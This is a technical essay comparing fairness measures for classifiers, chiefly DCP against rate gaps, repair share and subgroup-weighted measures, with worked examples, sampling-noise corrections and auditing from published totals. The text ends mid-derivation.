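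Consider only the people with one true label. Let p be the lower of the two groups' rates of wrong predictions and q the higher, and let m_low and m_high be the masses of the corresponding cells. The best baseline is always one of the observed rates, so there are only two to try. If the baseline is p, only people in the group with the higher rate can fall outside it, and their share of the population is

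m_high × (q − p)/(1 − p)

If the baseline is q, only people in the other group can fall outside it, and their share is

m_low × (q − p)/q

DCP uses whichever is smaller, so the contribution of this true label is

(q − p) × the smaller of m_high/(1 − p) and m_low/q

The same calculation for the other true label gives the rest of DCP. In the original screening example, the miss rates contribute 0.20 × 0.10/0.80 = 0.025, and the false positive rates contribute 0.10 × 0.10/0.90 = 0.011. These add up to 3.6%, as before.

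The first factor, q − p, is the rate gap. With two groups and two classes, DCP is a weighted sum of two rate gaps, so the dispute over whether to use DCP or differences is about the weights. Both candidates for the weight are proportional to the mass of a cell, so the weight shrinks when a label is rare and its cells are small.

The weight also depends on which group has the higher rate. If both rates are very low, 1 − p is almost 1 and m_low/q is usually large, so the weight is roughly m_high. DCP is then roughly the share of the population affected by the extra mistakes in the worse-treated group, compared with what that group would have at the other group's rate. With a rare disease and false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, this share is about 0.02% if group B has the higher rate and 0.08% if the much larger group A does.

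This explains why DCP rose from 3.6% to 4.6% when group B's false positive rate fell from 20% to 5%. The gap halved from 10 points to 5, but group A now had the higher rate, and the weight on the gap increased from 0.11 to 0.42.

At higher rates, the weight can instead be greater for the smaller group. In Speicher and colleagues' example with false positive rates of 60% and 80%, the weight is 0.75 when the smaller group has the higher rate and 0.375 when the larger group does. An auditor would have trouble guessing the weight without doing the calculation, which is easy.

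### Two ceilings

DCP is a minimum over all baselines, so any single baseline gives an upper limit on it. Two baselines give especially informative limits, and both limits follow from the published formula for any number of groups and classes.

DCP can't exceed a classifier's error rate, because one of the possible baselines is a classifier that is never wrong. An accurate classifier therefore can't have a high DCP, however unevenly its few mistakes are spread across groups.

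DCP reached this limit in some experiments. In 2025, Sabato and colleagues trained 15 decision trees on US census data, with the state where people work as the protected attribute. For two of the trees, with errors of 1.85% and 1.96%, DCP equaled the error. For two others, with errors of 0.87% and 2.32%, DCP was at least 98% of the error. An auditor who already knew the error rates of these four trees would have learned almost nothing from DCP.

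The formula suggests a reason. Any baseline that allows for mistakes entirely leaves out the cells where the classifier makes none. An accurate classifier probably makes no mistakes in many of the cells for individual states, which favors a baseline without mistakes. With that baseline, DCP counts every mistake as a departure.

The true DCP can't be above the error. This also helps when there are three or more classes, because Sabato and colleagues can then only calculate lower and upper bounds for DCP. For two of the trees, their upper bounds were 3.81% and 23.61%, but the errors were 3.36% and 22.61%, so an auditor could have used the errors as tighter upper bounds without any further calculation.

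The other useful baseline is the confusion matrix of the largest group, which limits DCP to the share of the population outside that group (20% in the screening example). If there are only two groups and one makes up 1% of the population, DCP is at most 1%, even if the classifier is always wrong about that group and always right about the other.

Sabato and Yom-Tov use the Adult income data, in which the racial categories differ greatly in size. White people are 85.66% of their sample, so no classifier can have a DCP above 14.34% for race. American Indians and Eskimos, who share a category, are 0.98% of the sample, and 11.95% of them have high incomes, so these high earners are about 0.12% of the sample. A classifier that missed all of them and identified every other high earner would have a gap of 100 points in miss rates, but these errors would add at most 0.12 points to DCP.

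DCP is hard to compare between protected attributes because their ceilings can differ. Men are 66.7% of the same sample, so the ceiling for sex is 33.3%. A DCP of 5% would be about a third of the ceiling for race but 15% of the ceiling for sex.

### Dividing by prevalence

Sabato and Yom-Tov adjust for rarity when they plot results for several cancers, including some results from a classifier that uses people's web searches to detect cancer. They divide each cancer's DCP and error by its prevalence, the share of the population who have it (or, in another experiment, die of it), so that readers can compare common and rare cancers. After this adjustment, the lowest DCP consistent with the published totals is 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer.

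The adjustment is reasonable, but it changes what the number means. If 10 people in 100,000 had a cancer, an adjusted value of 35% would mean that 3.5 people in 100,000 fell outside the baseline, which is an unadjusted DCP of 0.0035%. One advantage Sabato and Yom-Tov claim for DCP is that auditors can compare and combine it with error without rescaling. That is still true for a single cancer, because Sabato and Yom-Tov divide both DCP and error by the same number, but comparing cancers evidently requires rescaling.

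DCP counts both patients and healthy people who fall outside the baseline, so the adjusted value equals the share of patients whom the classifier treats differently only when no healthy people are counted. This is the case in the reworked screening example, where five of the 100 people with the condition fall outside the baseline and the result is 5%. If the false positive rates were 10% in group A and 20% in group B, as in the original example, 220 healthy people would also fall outside the baseline. The total would be 225, and dividing by 100 patients would give 225%.

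So the adjusted value is a number of people per patient. Some of those people may be healthy, and the value has no fixed upper limit. The axis of one plot runs to 1.4, or 140%. A value near 100% doesn't mean that the classifier treats nearly all patients unequally.

A cleaner adjustment would report a separate figure for each true label. DCP is already a sum over these labels, so the auditor can divide each label's contribution by the share of the population with that label. In the original screening example, 250 of the 5,000 people with the condition (5%) and 111 of the 5,000 healthy people (2.2%) fall outside the baseline. Each percentage is a share of the people with that label, and the 5% stays the same if only one person in a hundred has the condition. With two classes, neither share can exceed 50%.

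This removes the effect of rare labels but not of small groups. If group B were 1% of the population instead of 20%, and the miss rates were still 20% and 40%, only 0.25% of the people with the condition would fall outside the baseline.

### Simpler counts of people

An auditor who wants to measure unfairness as a share of the population can use the repair share, which doesn't require baselines or nuisance distributions.

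To calculate it for one true label and two groups, choose a common rate t somewhere between p and q. The share of the population whose predictions must change is

m_low × (t − p) + m_high × (q − t)

This is a straight line in t, so it is lowest at one end, where the auditor leaves the larger cell alone and changes only the smaller one. The repair share for that label is therefore

(q − p) × the smaller of m_low and m_high

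In the original screening example, this is 20% of 1,000 people plus 10% of another 1,000, or 300 people. For DCP, the number is 361. The only difference between the formulas is that DCP divides one mass by 1 − p and the other by q before taking the smaller.

Those divisors can make a large difference. In the example with false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the repair share is about 0.02% whichever group has the higher rate, but DCP is four times as large when group A has the higher rate as when the other group does. In Speicher and colleagues' example, the repair share is 6% in both directions, while DCP is 7.5% in one direction and 15% in the other.

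Because the repair share is symmetric, it can count people in the better-off group instead of the people a disparity harms. Suppose the miss rates in the original example were reversed, 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The smallest change that would equalize them is to miss another 200 people in group B, since bringing group A down to 20% would mean finding 800 more of its cases. The repair share would still be 2%. DCP would be 5%, or 500 people, all of them members of group B whose condition the classifier had correctly detected. Neither number includes the 800 people in group A who would have been correctly diagnosed at group B's miss rate. An auditor who wants to know how many people a disparity harms can multiply the gap by the size of the worse-off cell.

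Kearns, Neel and colleagues proposed a gap weighted by size in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), before Sabato and Yom-Tov introduced DCP. For false positives, they take the difference between a group's rate and the whole population's rate, and multiply it by the share of the population who are healthy members of the group. A classifier passes if this product is at most a tolerance γ for every group.

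In the original screening example, the overall false positive rate is 12%. Group B's rate is 8 points higher and its healthy members are 10% of the population, so the product is 0.8%. Group A's rate is 2 points lower and its healthy members are 40% of the population, which also gives 0.8%. With only two groups the products are always equal, because the overall rate is closer to the rate of the larger cell by exactly the right amount. In terms of the gap, the product is

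(q − p) × m_low × m_high/(m_low + m_high)

This always lies between half the repair share and the whole of it. Kearns and colleagues note that the calculation for miss rates is symmetric, so for one true label and two groups, all these measures can go in the same table:

| Measure | Weight on the gap | Misses, original example | False positives, original example | Misses when 1% have the condition |
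| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate gap | 1 | 20 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Kearns and colleagues | m_low × m_high/(m_low + m_high) | 160 people | 80 people | 3.2 people |
| Repair share | the smaller of m_low and m_high | 200 people | 100 people | 4 people |
| DCP | the smaller of m_high/(1 − p) and m_low/q | 250 people | 111 people | 5 people |

The measures in the last three rows give much the same result. For a rare condition, choosing among them matters far less than choosing between any of them and the plain gap.

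### Weighting by group size

Kearns and colleagues weighted deviations by group size because they wanted to check enormous families of overlapping subgroups, where some exceptions are unavoidable. For example, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group that consists of exactly the people it misclassifies. The weighting allows large deviations in small groups. If γ is 0.5%, the selection rate can differ from the overall rate by 5 points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and by 50 points for a group that makes up 1%. A group smaller than 0.5% can never fail the test.

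Weighting also makes the estimates more stable. A group's rate is less certain when the group is smaller in the auditor's sample, but its weight shrinks faster than the uncertainty grows. If a group's share of the sample is a quarter as large, the usual margin of error for its rate doubles, while the margin for the weighted gap halves. This is why Kearns and colleagues can guarantee accurate estimates for all their subgroups at once, given enough data.

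Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this gives the least protection to the people who are most likely to need it. They illustrate the problem with a classifier that gives a positive prediction to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, and then vary the size of the minority. The table applies the same rates to people who all have the same true label, so that it can include DCP:

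| Minority's share | Rate gap | Kearns and colleagues | Repair share | DCP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70 points | 17.5% | 35% | 38.9% |
| 10% | 70 points | 6.3% | 7% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 70 points | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

When the minority makes up 1% of the population instead of half, Kearns and colleagues' measure of unfairness is 25 times smaller, and every other measure except the gap is about forty times smaller or more. The classifier looks much fairer by these measures, but each member of the minority still has a 10% chance of a positive prediction, compared with 80% for everyone else.

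Foulds and colleagues also calculated the weighted gap for each group in the Adult data, including intersectional groups such as Black women from the United States. This gap tended to be larger for larger groups. Since the final score is the highest of these values, a small group will rarely determine it. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) makes the same objection to weighting by size, and adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

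Foulds and colleagues wrote before DCP existed, but their objection also applies to it. DCP adds up contributions from all the groups instead of taking the highest. A small group therefore always contributes to the total, but its contribution can't exceed its share of the population.

Foulds and colleagues' own measure, differential fairness, is the smallest ε for which every ratio between two groups' probabilities of the same outcome lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. In their example the most extreme ratio is 80% to 10%, so ε is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08, whatever the size of the minority. But ε becomes infinite when an outcome never occurs in one group but occurs in another. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the measure covers groups of any size but works less well when data on narrow intersections are sparse. Foulds and colleagues reduce the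 problem by adding prior information to the counts, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026).

They also mention a simpler remedy, dropping the group's size from Kearns and colleagues' formula. This leaves the unweighted gap between each group and the population, but loses the statistical guarantee that came with weighting by size.

Foulds and colleagues acknowledge a case for weighting by size, which they connect to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. On that view, it can be right to help a large group at the expense of a small one. But they object that the same view can justify a situation in which many people are badly off, and that a measure weighted by size doesn't protect minorities.

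### Severity and numbers

The disagreement is about whether to measure how badly a disparity affects the people exposed to it or how many people it affects. Suppose a hospital uses two screening tools on the same 10,000 people and can fix only one. The first looks for a condition that 1% of them have, and misses 20% of cases in group A and 40% in group B. The second looks for a condition that half of them have, and misses 20% of cases in group A and 22% in group B. Each tool has the same false positive rate in both groups.

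| | Rare condition | Common condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss-rate gap | 20 points | 2 points |
| Repair share | 4 people | 20 people |
| DCP | 5 people | 25 people |

The tool for the rare condition is ten times as unfair when measured by the rate gap, while the tool for the common condition is five times as unfair by either count of people. If the two conditions are equally serious, closing the gap for the common one would prevent more missed diagnoses. But a patient in group B with the rare condition is still twice as likely to go undiagnosed as a patient in group A with the same condition, however few people are affected.

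A hospital with limited money has good reason to look at the counts. A regulator deciding whether patients in group B get an acceptable standard of care should look at the gap, because the answer shouldn't depend on the size of the group. If the rare condition is much deadlier than the common one, the hospital may also want to fix the first tool, but none of these measures accounts for the harm of a missed diagnosis.

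An auditor doesn't have to choose one measure in advance. If the auditor publishes each group's error rates and the number of people in each cell, readers can calculate the gap, the repair share and DCP. They can't calculate all three from DCP alone, because a DCP of 0.05% could come from a 20-point gap among a group's 20 patients or a 0.4-point gap among 1,000.

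## Many groups, many classes and limited samples

With two groups and two classes, DCP is a weighted sum of two rate gaps. With many groups, DCP can differ between classifiers that have the same largest gap, because that gap depends only on the two most extreme groups.

Suppose that everyone in 50 equally large groups has a disease, and that a classifier misses 10% of the people in some groups and 30% in the others. The largest gap between groups is 20 percentage points whether one group has the higher rate or 25 do. With a baseline of 10%, the share of a 30% group that falls outside the baseline is 0.20/0.90, or 22%. DCP is therefore 0.4% if one group has the higher rate (22% of 2% of the people) and 11% if 25 groups do (22% of half the people).

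The table compares other ways of summarizing the same rates and adds a classifier whose 50 miss rates are evenly spaced from 10% to 30%.

| Measure | One group at 30% | 25 groups at 30% | Evenly spaced rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest gap | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Largest difference from the overall rate | 19.6 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Sum of gaps over all 1,225 pairs | 980 points | 12,500 points | 8,500 points |
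| Average gap over all pairs | 0.8 points | 10.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Repair share | 0.4% | 10% | 5.1% |
| DCP | 0.4% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

Summed and averaged gaps also distinguish a case where one group deviates from a case where 25 do. The sum is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of groups, but the average is the expected gap between two groups picked at random. Sabato and Yom-Tov argue that gaps become even harder to interpret when an attribute has many values, since an auditor has to take every pair into account. This objection is fair for the sum but not for the average. If the groups differ in size, the auditor can weight each pair by the sizes of its groups, so that Wyoming counts less than California.

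Comparing each group with the overall rate works less well than using the largest gap, because it makes the classifier with one deviating group look less fair than the classifier with 25. When half the groups have the higher rate, the overall rate rises to 20%, so no group is more than 10 points from it.

When the rates are evenly spaced, the repair share is about half what it is for 25 deviating groups, but DCP is hardly lower. At low rates, explaining a group whose rate is slightly above the baseline requires many people outside the baseline. The best baseline is therefore near the bottom of the range, at about 12%, and most groups are well above it.

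The classifier misses three times as many cases in the one deviating group as in any other, yet a DCP of 0.4% or an average gap of 0.8 points looks negligible. The largest gap is therefore worth reporting too, as with rare conditions.

### Computing DCP for many classes

With more than two classes, trying each observed rate as the baseline no longer finds the best one. The prediction that sets the limit for a cell can change as the baseline moves, so the total has many local minima, and a descent search can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient exact method, though they don't prove that none exists.

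The published formula allows an exact search when there are few classes. The baselines can be divided into regions in which the prediction that sets each group's limit stays the same. Within each region, the total is a concave function of the baseline, so its lowest value is at a corner. With 50 groups and three classes, there are fewer than 8,000 corners to check for each true label, which a computer can do easily, but with eight classes there are more than 10¹⁷.

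Sabato and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound instead. For the lower bound, they single out one prediction and merge all the others, which leaves a two-class problem with an exact solution. They do this for every prediction and keep the highest result, which can't exceed the true value because merging predictions never raises DCP.

This bound can be loose. In the earlier example, where heart attacks are mistaken for strokes in one group and for anxiety attacks in the other, 600 patients fall outside the best baseline. Singling out either strokes or anxiety attacks accounts for only 300 of them, and singling out correct diagnoses accounts for none.

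An auditor can often get a better lower bound by also trying other mergers. In the earlier example with four diagnoses, about 313 patients fall outside the best baseline. Singling out one diagnosis gives a lower bound of 167, but merging heart attack with stroke and anxiety with indigestion gives 250. There are only 127 ways to merge eight classes into two, so trying them all takes little computation.

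Any baseline gives an upper bound, but a good one is hard to find. The average of the groups' confusion matrices is often a terrible baseline, even though it seems a natural choice. In the heart attack example, it leaves out all 2,000 patients because it includes both wrong diagnoses, while each group receives only one.

Sabato and colleagues start from a greedy baseline, built one label at a time. They merge all predictions but one and find the best rate for that one. They then separate another prediction from the merged set and choose its rate without changing the rates already fixed. Each step can be solved exactly, but an early choice can lead to a worse baseline. If the procedure begins with correct diagnoses of heart attacks, it fixes their rate at 70%, because that is the rate in both groups. It must then divide the other 30% between strokes and anxiety attacks, and the best division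 leaves out 1,000 patients. If it begins with strokes, it finds the best baseline, which leaves out 600. The order is arbitrary, so they try ten random orders.

They then improve the baseline by sequential linear programming. A linear program minimizes a linear function under linear constraints, and standard software can solve large ones exactly. DCP isn't linear, so they adapt it in two ways. Because η (the share of a cell outside the baseline) is a curved function of the baseline, they replace each curve with its tangent at the current baseline. Each cell also takes the largest of several η values, so they give each cell an unknown c, which must be at least as large as η for every prediction, and minimize the weighted sum of these unknowns. After solving this linear program, they move the baseline toward the solution by a step that reduces the true total, draw new tangents and repeat. The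 search ends at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest.

Computing the repair share requires none of this, because it is a linear program, so any local minimum is global. The unknowns are the common row of rates and the amount by which each group's rates differ from it. With 50 groups and eight classes, there are about 400 unknowns for each true label. DCP is never below the repair share, so the repair share is another lower bound on DCP. In the example with four diagnoses, this bound is 200 patients.

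### Tests on census and birth records

Besides the 15 decision trees trained on US Census data, Sabato and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbor classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar people in the training data) and small neural networks. Each classifier predicted an attribute with three to nine possible values, and the protected attribute was again state of work. The table gives medians calculated from their results.

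| Classifier | Number | Error | Lower bound on DCP | Upper bound on DCP | Ratio of the bounds | Range of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 15 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 1.21 | 1.00 to 2.85 |
| Nearest neighbor | 17 | 26.2% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 1.43 | 1.21 to 2.59 |
| Neural network | 17 | 10.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.28 | 1.02 to 2.60 |

Sabato and colleagues describe the ratios as close to 1 in most cases. This is generous, because the bounds are within 5% of each other for seven of the trees, two of the neural networks and none of the nearest-neighbor classifiers. The largest ratio, 2.85, is for a tree with eight classes, which has a lower bound of 8.29% and an upper bound of 23.61%. Using the tree's error, 22.61%, as the upper bound reduces the ratio only to 2.73, so an auditor couldn't tell whether this tree treats a twelfth of the population differently or more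 than a fifth.

The greedy start and the linear programming both helped. For one tree with three classes, the average baseline gave an upper bound of 42.17%, which linear programming reduced only to 32.39%. The greedy baseline gave 5.92%, which linear programming reduced to 5.28%. Before linear programming, the greedy baseline can be worse than the average. For a tree with five classes, the greedy baseline gave 43.01% and the average gave 7.14%, but linear programming reduced these to 3.91% and 6.61%.

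The other test used records of about 3.8 million US births in 2017. Three classifiers predicted which of five types of labor each birth would involve, such as spontaneous or cesarean, from information available beforehand. Their error rates were between 22% and 31%. Sabato and colleagues measured DCP for four protected attributes: who attended the birth, who paid for it, the mother's race and the father's race. Every value was between 0.58% and 2.08%, so the classifiers made similar mistakes in every group, even though they were often wrong.

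The bounds were also much tighter. In ten of the twelve combinations of classifier and attribute, the upper bound was at most 9% above the lower one. The largest ratio of upper to lower bound was 1.71, for the decision tree and the mother's race (the paper's text gives a maximum of 1.58, but its table contradicts this). The bounds were probably tighter partly because these attributes have far fewer values than state of work.

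### Why noise looks like unfairness

None of these tables includes confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much of the DCP in the Census results comes from chance differences between small states. Chance differences almost always make a classifier look less fair than it is.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier has a rate of 50% in each of two groups, and an auditor samples 2,000 people from one and 500 from the other. Over many audits, the signed difference between the estimated rates averages zero. The absolute gap averages 1.99 percentage points, because it can't be negative and so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

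The inflation almost disappears when the true gap is large. If an updated model has rates of 50% and 55%, its measured gap exceeds the true gap of 5 points by only 0.04 points on average. An auditor who compares the two models will therefore find an average increase of 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such audits makes the estimate more stable but leaves it about 2 points too low.

Having many groups makes matters worse, because the largest gap compares the group that was luckiest in the sample with the one that was unluckiest. Suppose an auditor samples 200 people with the disease from each of the 50 groups. These are the approximate average estimates over repeated samples:

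| True miss rates | Largest gap: true, estimated | Average gap: true, estimated | DCP: true, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% in every group | 0, 9.5 points | 0, 2.4 points | 0, 4% |
| 30% in one group, 10% elsewhere | 20, 24 points | 0.8, 3.1 points | 0.4%, 4.5% |
| 30% in 25 groups, 10% elsewhere | 20, 30 points | 10.2, 11.7 points | 11.1%, 14% |

In a sample of 10,000 people, a perfectly fair classifier has an estimated DCP of 4%, nine times the true DCP of a classifier that badly mistreats one group. The two classifiers' estimated DCPs differ by only about half a point. Their largest gaps are much easier to tell apart, at 9.5 points for the fair classifier and 24 for the unfair one. DCP better shows how widespread a disparity is, but in a sample of this size the largest gap is better at revealing a single badly treated group.

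An auditor can estimate how much DCP would arise by chance by shuffling the predictions at random among people with the same true label and recalculating it. Shuffling breaks any link between group and prediction among these people, so any remaining DCP is due to chance. Repeating this many times shows whether the original figure is unusually high.

### Correcting for noise

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six common summaries of differences between groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio, the average distance from the mean and the variance. They split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. Every summary was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer who tested a model across 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that it was less fair across languages, even if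 the true differences were the same.

The variance has the advantage that the size of its bias is known:

average estimated variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

For a rate Y estimated from n people, the sampling variance is approximately Y(1 − Y)/n. Lum and colleagues subtract the average of these terms from the estimated variance across groups, and report zero if the result is negative. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954. In the example with 50 groups, noise adds about 0.00045 to the variance and the one group at 30% adds 0.0008, so the corrected variance can reveal that group.

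Confidence intervals need a further correction. The bootstrap, a standard way of calculating them, draws many new samples from the original sample and recalculates the measure each time. The original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract

2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n²

for each group in each new sample, which is roughly twice the original correction. They tested this on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups. The table shows how often intervals that should contain the true variance 95% of the time actually did.

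| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, different rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, different rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was fair, the ordinary bootstrap never once gave an interval that included zero.

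The correction also changed the conclusion on the Adult income data. Lum and colleagues trained a model that was 87.3% accurate and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

This formula applies to the variance, not to DCP. An ordinary bootstrap interval for DCP would also be too high, because each resample adds noise to the groups' rates.

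### Whether DCP is as accurate as its inputs

Sabato and colleagues write that any inaccuracy in the estimated distribution leads to at most the same inaccuracy in DCP, because DCP is a fraction of the population. Sabato and Yom-Tov state more formally that if the inputs are consistent with a distribution within ε of the true one, DCP is off by at most ε. They don't say how to measure that distance.

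The usual choice is total variation distance, the smallest share of the population whose records would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The claim is false for this distance. Suppose that everyone has the same true label, that one group makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%, and that the classifier is wrong about half of each. The true DCP is zero. An auditor estimates the rate correctly in the large group, but gets 60% in the small one. Changing the predictions for a tenth of the small group would correct the data, so they are off by 1% of the population. With the large group's rate as the baseline, DCP is

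0.10 × (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.02

so it is off by 2%.

The discrepancy can be far greater when mistakes are rare. Suppose the small group is 1% of the population and the classifier is wrong about 1% of each group. If the auditor samples 50 people from the small group, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains no mistakes. Such a sample misrepresents only 0.01% of the population, but it makes the estimated DCP 0.99% instead of zero. The estimate is this high because a baseline with any mistakes would exclude the whole small group, and a baseline with none would exclude everyone in the large group whom the classifier gets wrong.

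The claim does hold if the distance is measured the way DCP measures departures from a baseline. Each cell's true rates are its baseline, and the distance is the smallest share of the cell that must fall outside that baseline to explain the estimated rates, summed over cells and weighted by mass. The estimated DCP can't exceed the true one by more than this distance. Swapping the true and estimated rates gives the bound on the opposite error. In the example with groups of 90% and 10%, the distance from the true rates to the estimated ones is 2%, exactly the error in DCP. But an auditor who knows that a rate is accurate to within 10 points can't calculate the distance from that alone, because it also depends on the rate.

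The repair share does satisfy the claim for total variation distance when the cells' masses are known. Changing the predictions for 1% of the population can change the repair share by at most one percentage point, and in the same example the estimated repair share is 1%.

Sabato and Yom-Tov also say that if each group's share of the population is accurate to within ε, DCP is off by at most ε times the number of groups. This is correct, but with 50 states and an error of up to 0.1 points in each state's share, it allows an error of 5 points in DCP, which is more than the upper bound for nine of the 15 decision trees.

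### Confidence intervals in recent audits

Recent work on uncertainty mostly concerns rates and gaps. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare each group's selection rate with that of everyone else. They calculate an interval for the gap from the normal distribution if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative predictions. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method that combines the observed counts with a flat prior to give a range of plausible gaps.

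A group can be too small for an audit to show that a classifier disadvantages it. If a classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show one, even when every member is rejected.

Combining several protected attributes quickly produces many small groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and Molina and Loiseau point out that some will probably have no members in the sample. A Bayesian estimate for an empty group depends entirely on the prior, so an audit can miss the worst-treated group.

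An audit can be inconclusive even for a group with dozens of members. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of early warning systems, includes 42 people whose gender is unknown. Their true positive rate is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 88%.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such intervals into a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of each gap that noise can't plausibly explain. If the interval for a gap runs from 3 to 13 points, the group contributes 3 points, and if the interval includes zero, it contributes nothing. The score is the average over all groups. This prevents a developer from sacrificing accuracy to close gaps that are only noise. But a very small group will nearly always contribute nothing, however badly the classifier treats it, so a score of zero can mean either that the classifier is fair or that the sample is too small.

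Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 groups and 95% intervals, an auditor should expect two or three apparent disparities even if the classifier is fair. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 groups, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which makes real disparities in small groups even harder to detect. The paper uses Wilson intervals for the individual rates because they work better than the usual formula for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for evaluating models on narrow subgroups, also provides Wilson intervals.

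The method used to construct a bootstrap interval can change an audit's conclusion. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits that tested whether updating a model had changed its gap in true positive rates by more than half a point. They compared two standard methods, which produced intervals of equal width but in different positions from the same data. The percentile method's interval included the true change in 92.2% of audits. It led to 78 correct conclusions and three incorrect ones, and left the rest undecided. The basic method's interval included the true change in only 84.6% of audits, but led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 incorrect ones. Thirteen of the incorrect conclusions were that updating had reduced the disparity when it hadn't.

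## Auditing a classifier from published totals

All of these measures require each group's error rates, which an outside auditor often can't get. Sabato and Yom-Tov give the example of a health insurer with a secret method for deciding who is at risk of diabetes. The insurer publishes only how many people it flags in each US state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is there. The auditor therefore knows each group's share of the population, its true rate (the share of its members who have the condition) and its selection rate. Nobody outside the company knows whether the people it flags are the ones with diabetes.

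An auditor can check demographic parity from selection rates alone. For equalized odds, those rates give only a range of possible violations, which can be wide.

### Two classifiers with the same totals

Sabato and Yom-Tov illustrate the problem with two regions of equal size. With 1,000 people in each, the totals are:

| Region | People | Have the condition | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
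| Right | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

The classifier flags 200 more people in the left region than have the condition, so it must make at least 200 mistakes. It makes exactly 200 if it flags all 300 people with the condition and 200 of the 700 healthy people in the left region, and only the 700 people with the condition in the right region. Its error rate is then 200 out of 2,000, or 10%.

That classifier is unfair because its false positive rate is 28.6% in the left region and zero in the right. With a baseline of zero, 200 of the left region's 700 healthy people (28.6%) fall outside it. With a baseline of 28.6%, all 300 healthy people in the right region do. The baseline of zero is better because it leaves fewer people outside. Nobody with the condition has to fall outside the baseline for that group, so the total is 200 people and DCP is also 10%.

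Now suppose that the classifier satisfies equalized odds. Both regions then have the same false positive rate f and the same true positive rate t, and the totals give two equations:

0.7f + 0.3t = 0.5 (left)

0.3f + 0.7t = 0.7 (right)

The only solution is f = 0.35 and t = 0.85, so the classifier wrongly flags 35% of healthy people and misses 15% of people with the condition.

| | Accurate but unfair | Fair but inaccurate |
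| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, left and right | 28.6% and 0% | 35% and 35% |
| Miss rate, left and right | 0% and 0% | 15% and 15% |
| Mistakes, left and right | 200 and 0 | 290 and 210 |
| Error | 10% | 25% |
| DCP | 10% | 0% |

An auditor who sees only the totals can't tell which of these classifiers the company uses, or whether it uses one that is worse than both. But the totals rule out a perfectly fair classifier with an error below 25%.

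Minimum DCP is the lowest DCP of any set of confusion matrices that fits the totals. Here it is zero because the fair classifier fits them. If the totals are accurate, a minimum DCP above zero proves that the classifier violates equalized odds, even if the auditor has seen no individual predictions. The lowest possible error is easier to find. It is the absolute difference between each group's true rate and its selection rate, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size.

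### Discrepancy and the frontier

The totals also limit the discrepancy, which is the weighted sum β × DCP + (1 − β) × error. If the auditor counts the harm of treating one person differently as u and the harm of one mistake as e, β is u/(u + e). The minimum discrepancy is the lowest discrepancy consistent with the totals. It equals the minimum error when β = 0 and the minimum DCP when β = 1.

Varying β between these extremes traces a frontier of the best combinations of DCP and error that the totals allow. In the two-region example, the accurate classifier has the lowest discrepancy when β is below 0.6, and the fair one does when β is above 0.6. Switching from the accurate classifier to the fair one removes 10 points of DCP and adds 15 points of error, so the fair classifier has the lower discrepancy only if treating someone differently is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as a mistake.

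The frontier can also show how accurate a classifier could be if its DCP were known to be at most some limit. Sabato and Yom-Tov's method finds the smallest β whose solution respects the limit and uses that solution's error. This can overstate the lowest possible error, because minimizing a weighted sum skips parts of the frontier. With a limit of 9% in the two-region example, the method gives an error of at least 18.6%. But if the accurate classifier also missed 30 people in the right region and wrongly flagged 30 others there, the totals would be the same, DCP would be 8.7%, and the error would be only 13%. It is safer to join the method's points with straight lines and rule out only what lies below them.

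### How the search works

Finding the minimum discrepancy looks difficult, since every group has an unknown false positive rate f and an unknown miss rate m. The totals tie the two together, however. If a group's true rate is π and its selection rate is p, then

p = (1 − π)f + π(1 − m)

so f determines m. For fifty states that leaves fifty unknown rates, plus the two baseline rates.

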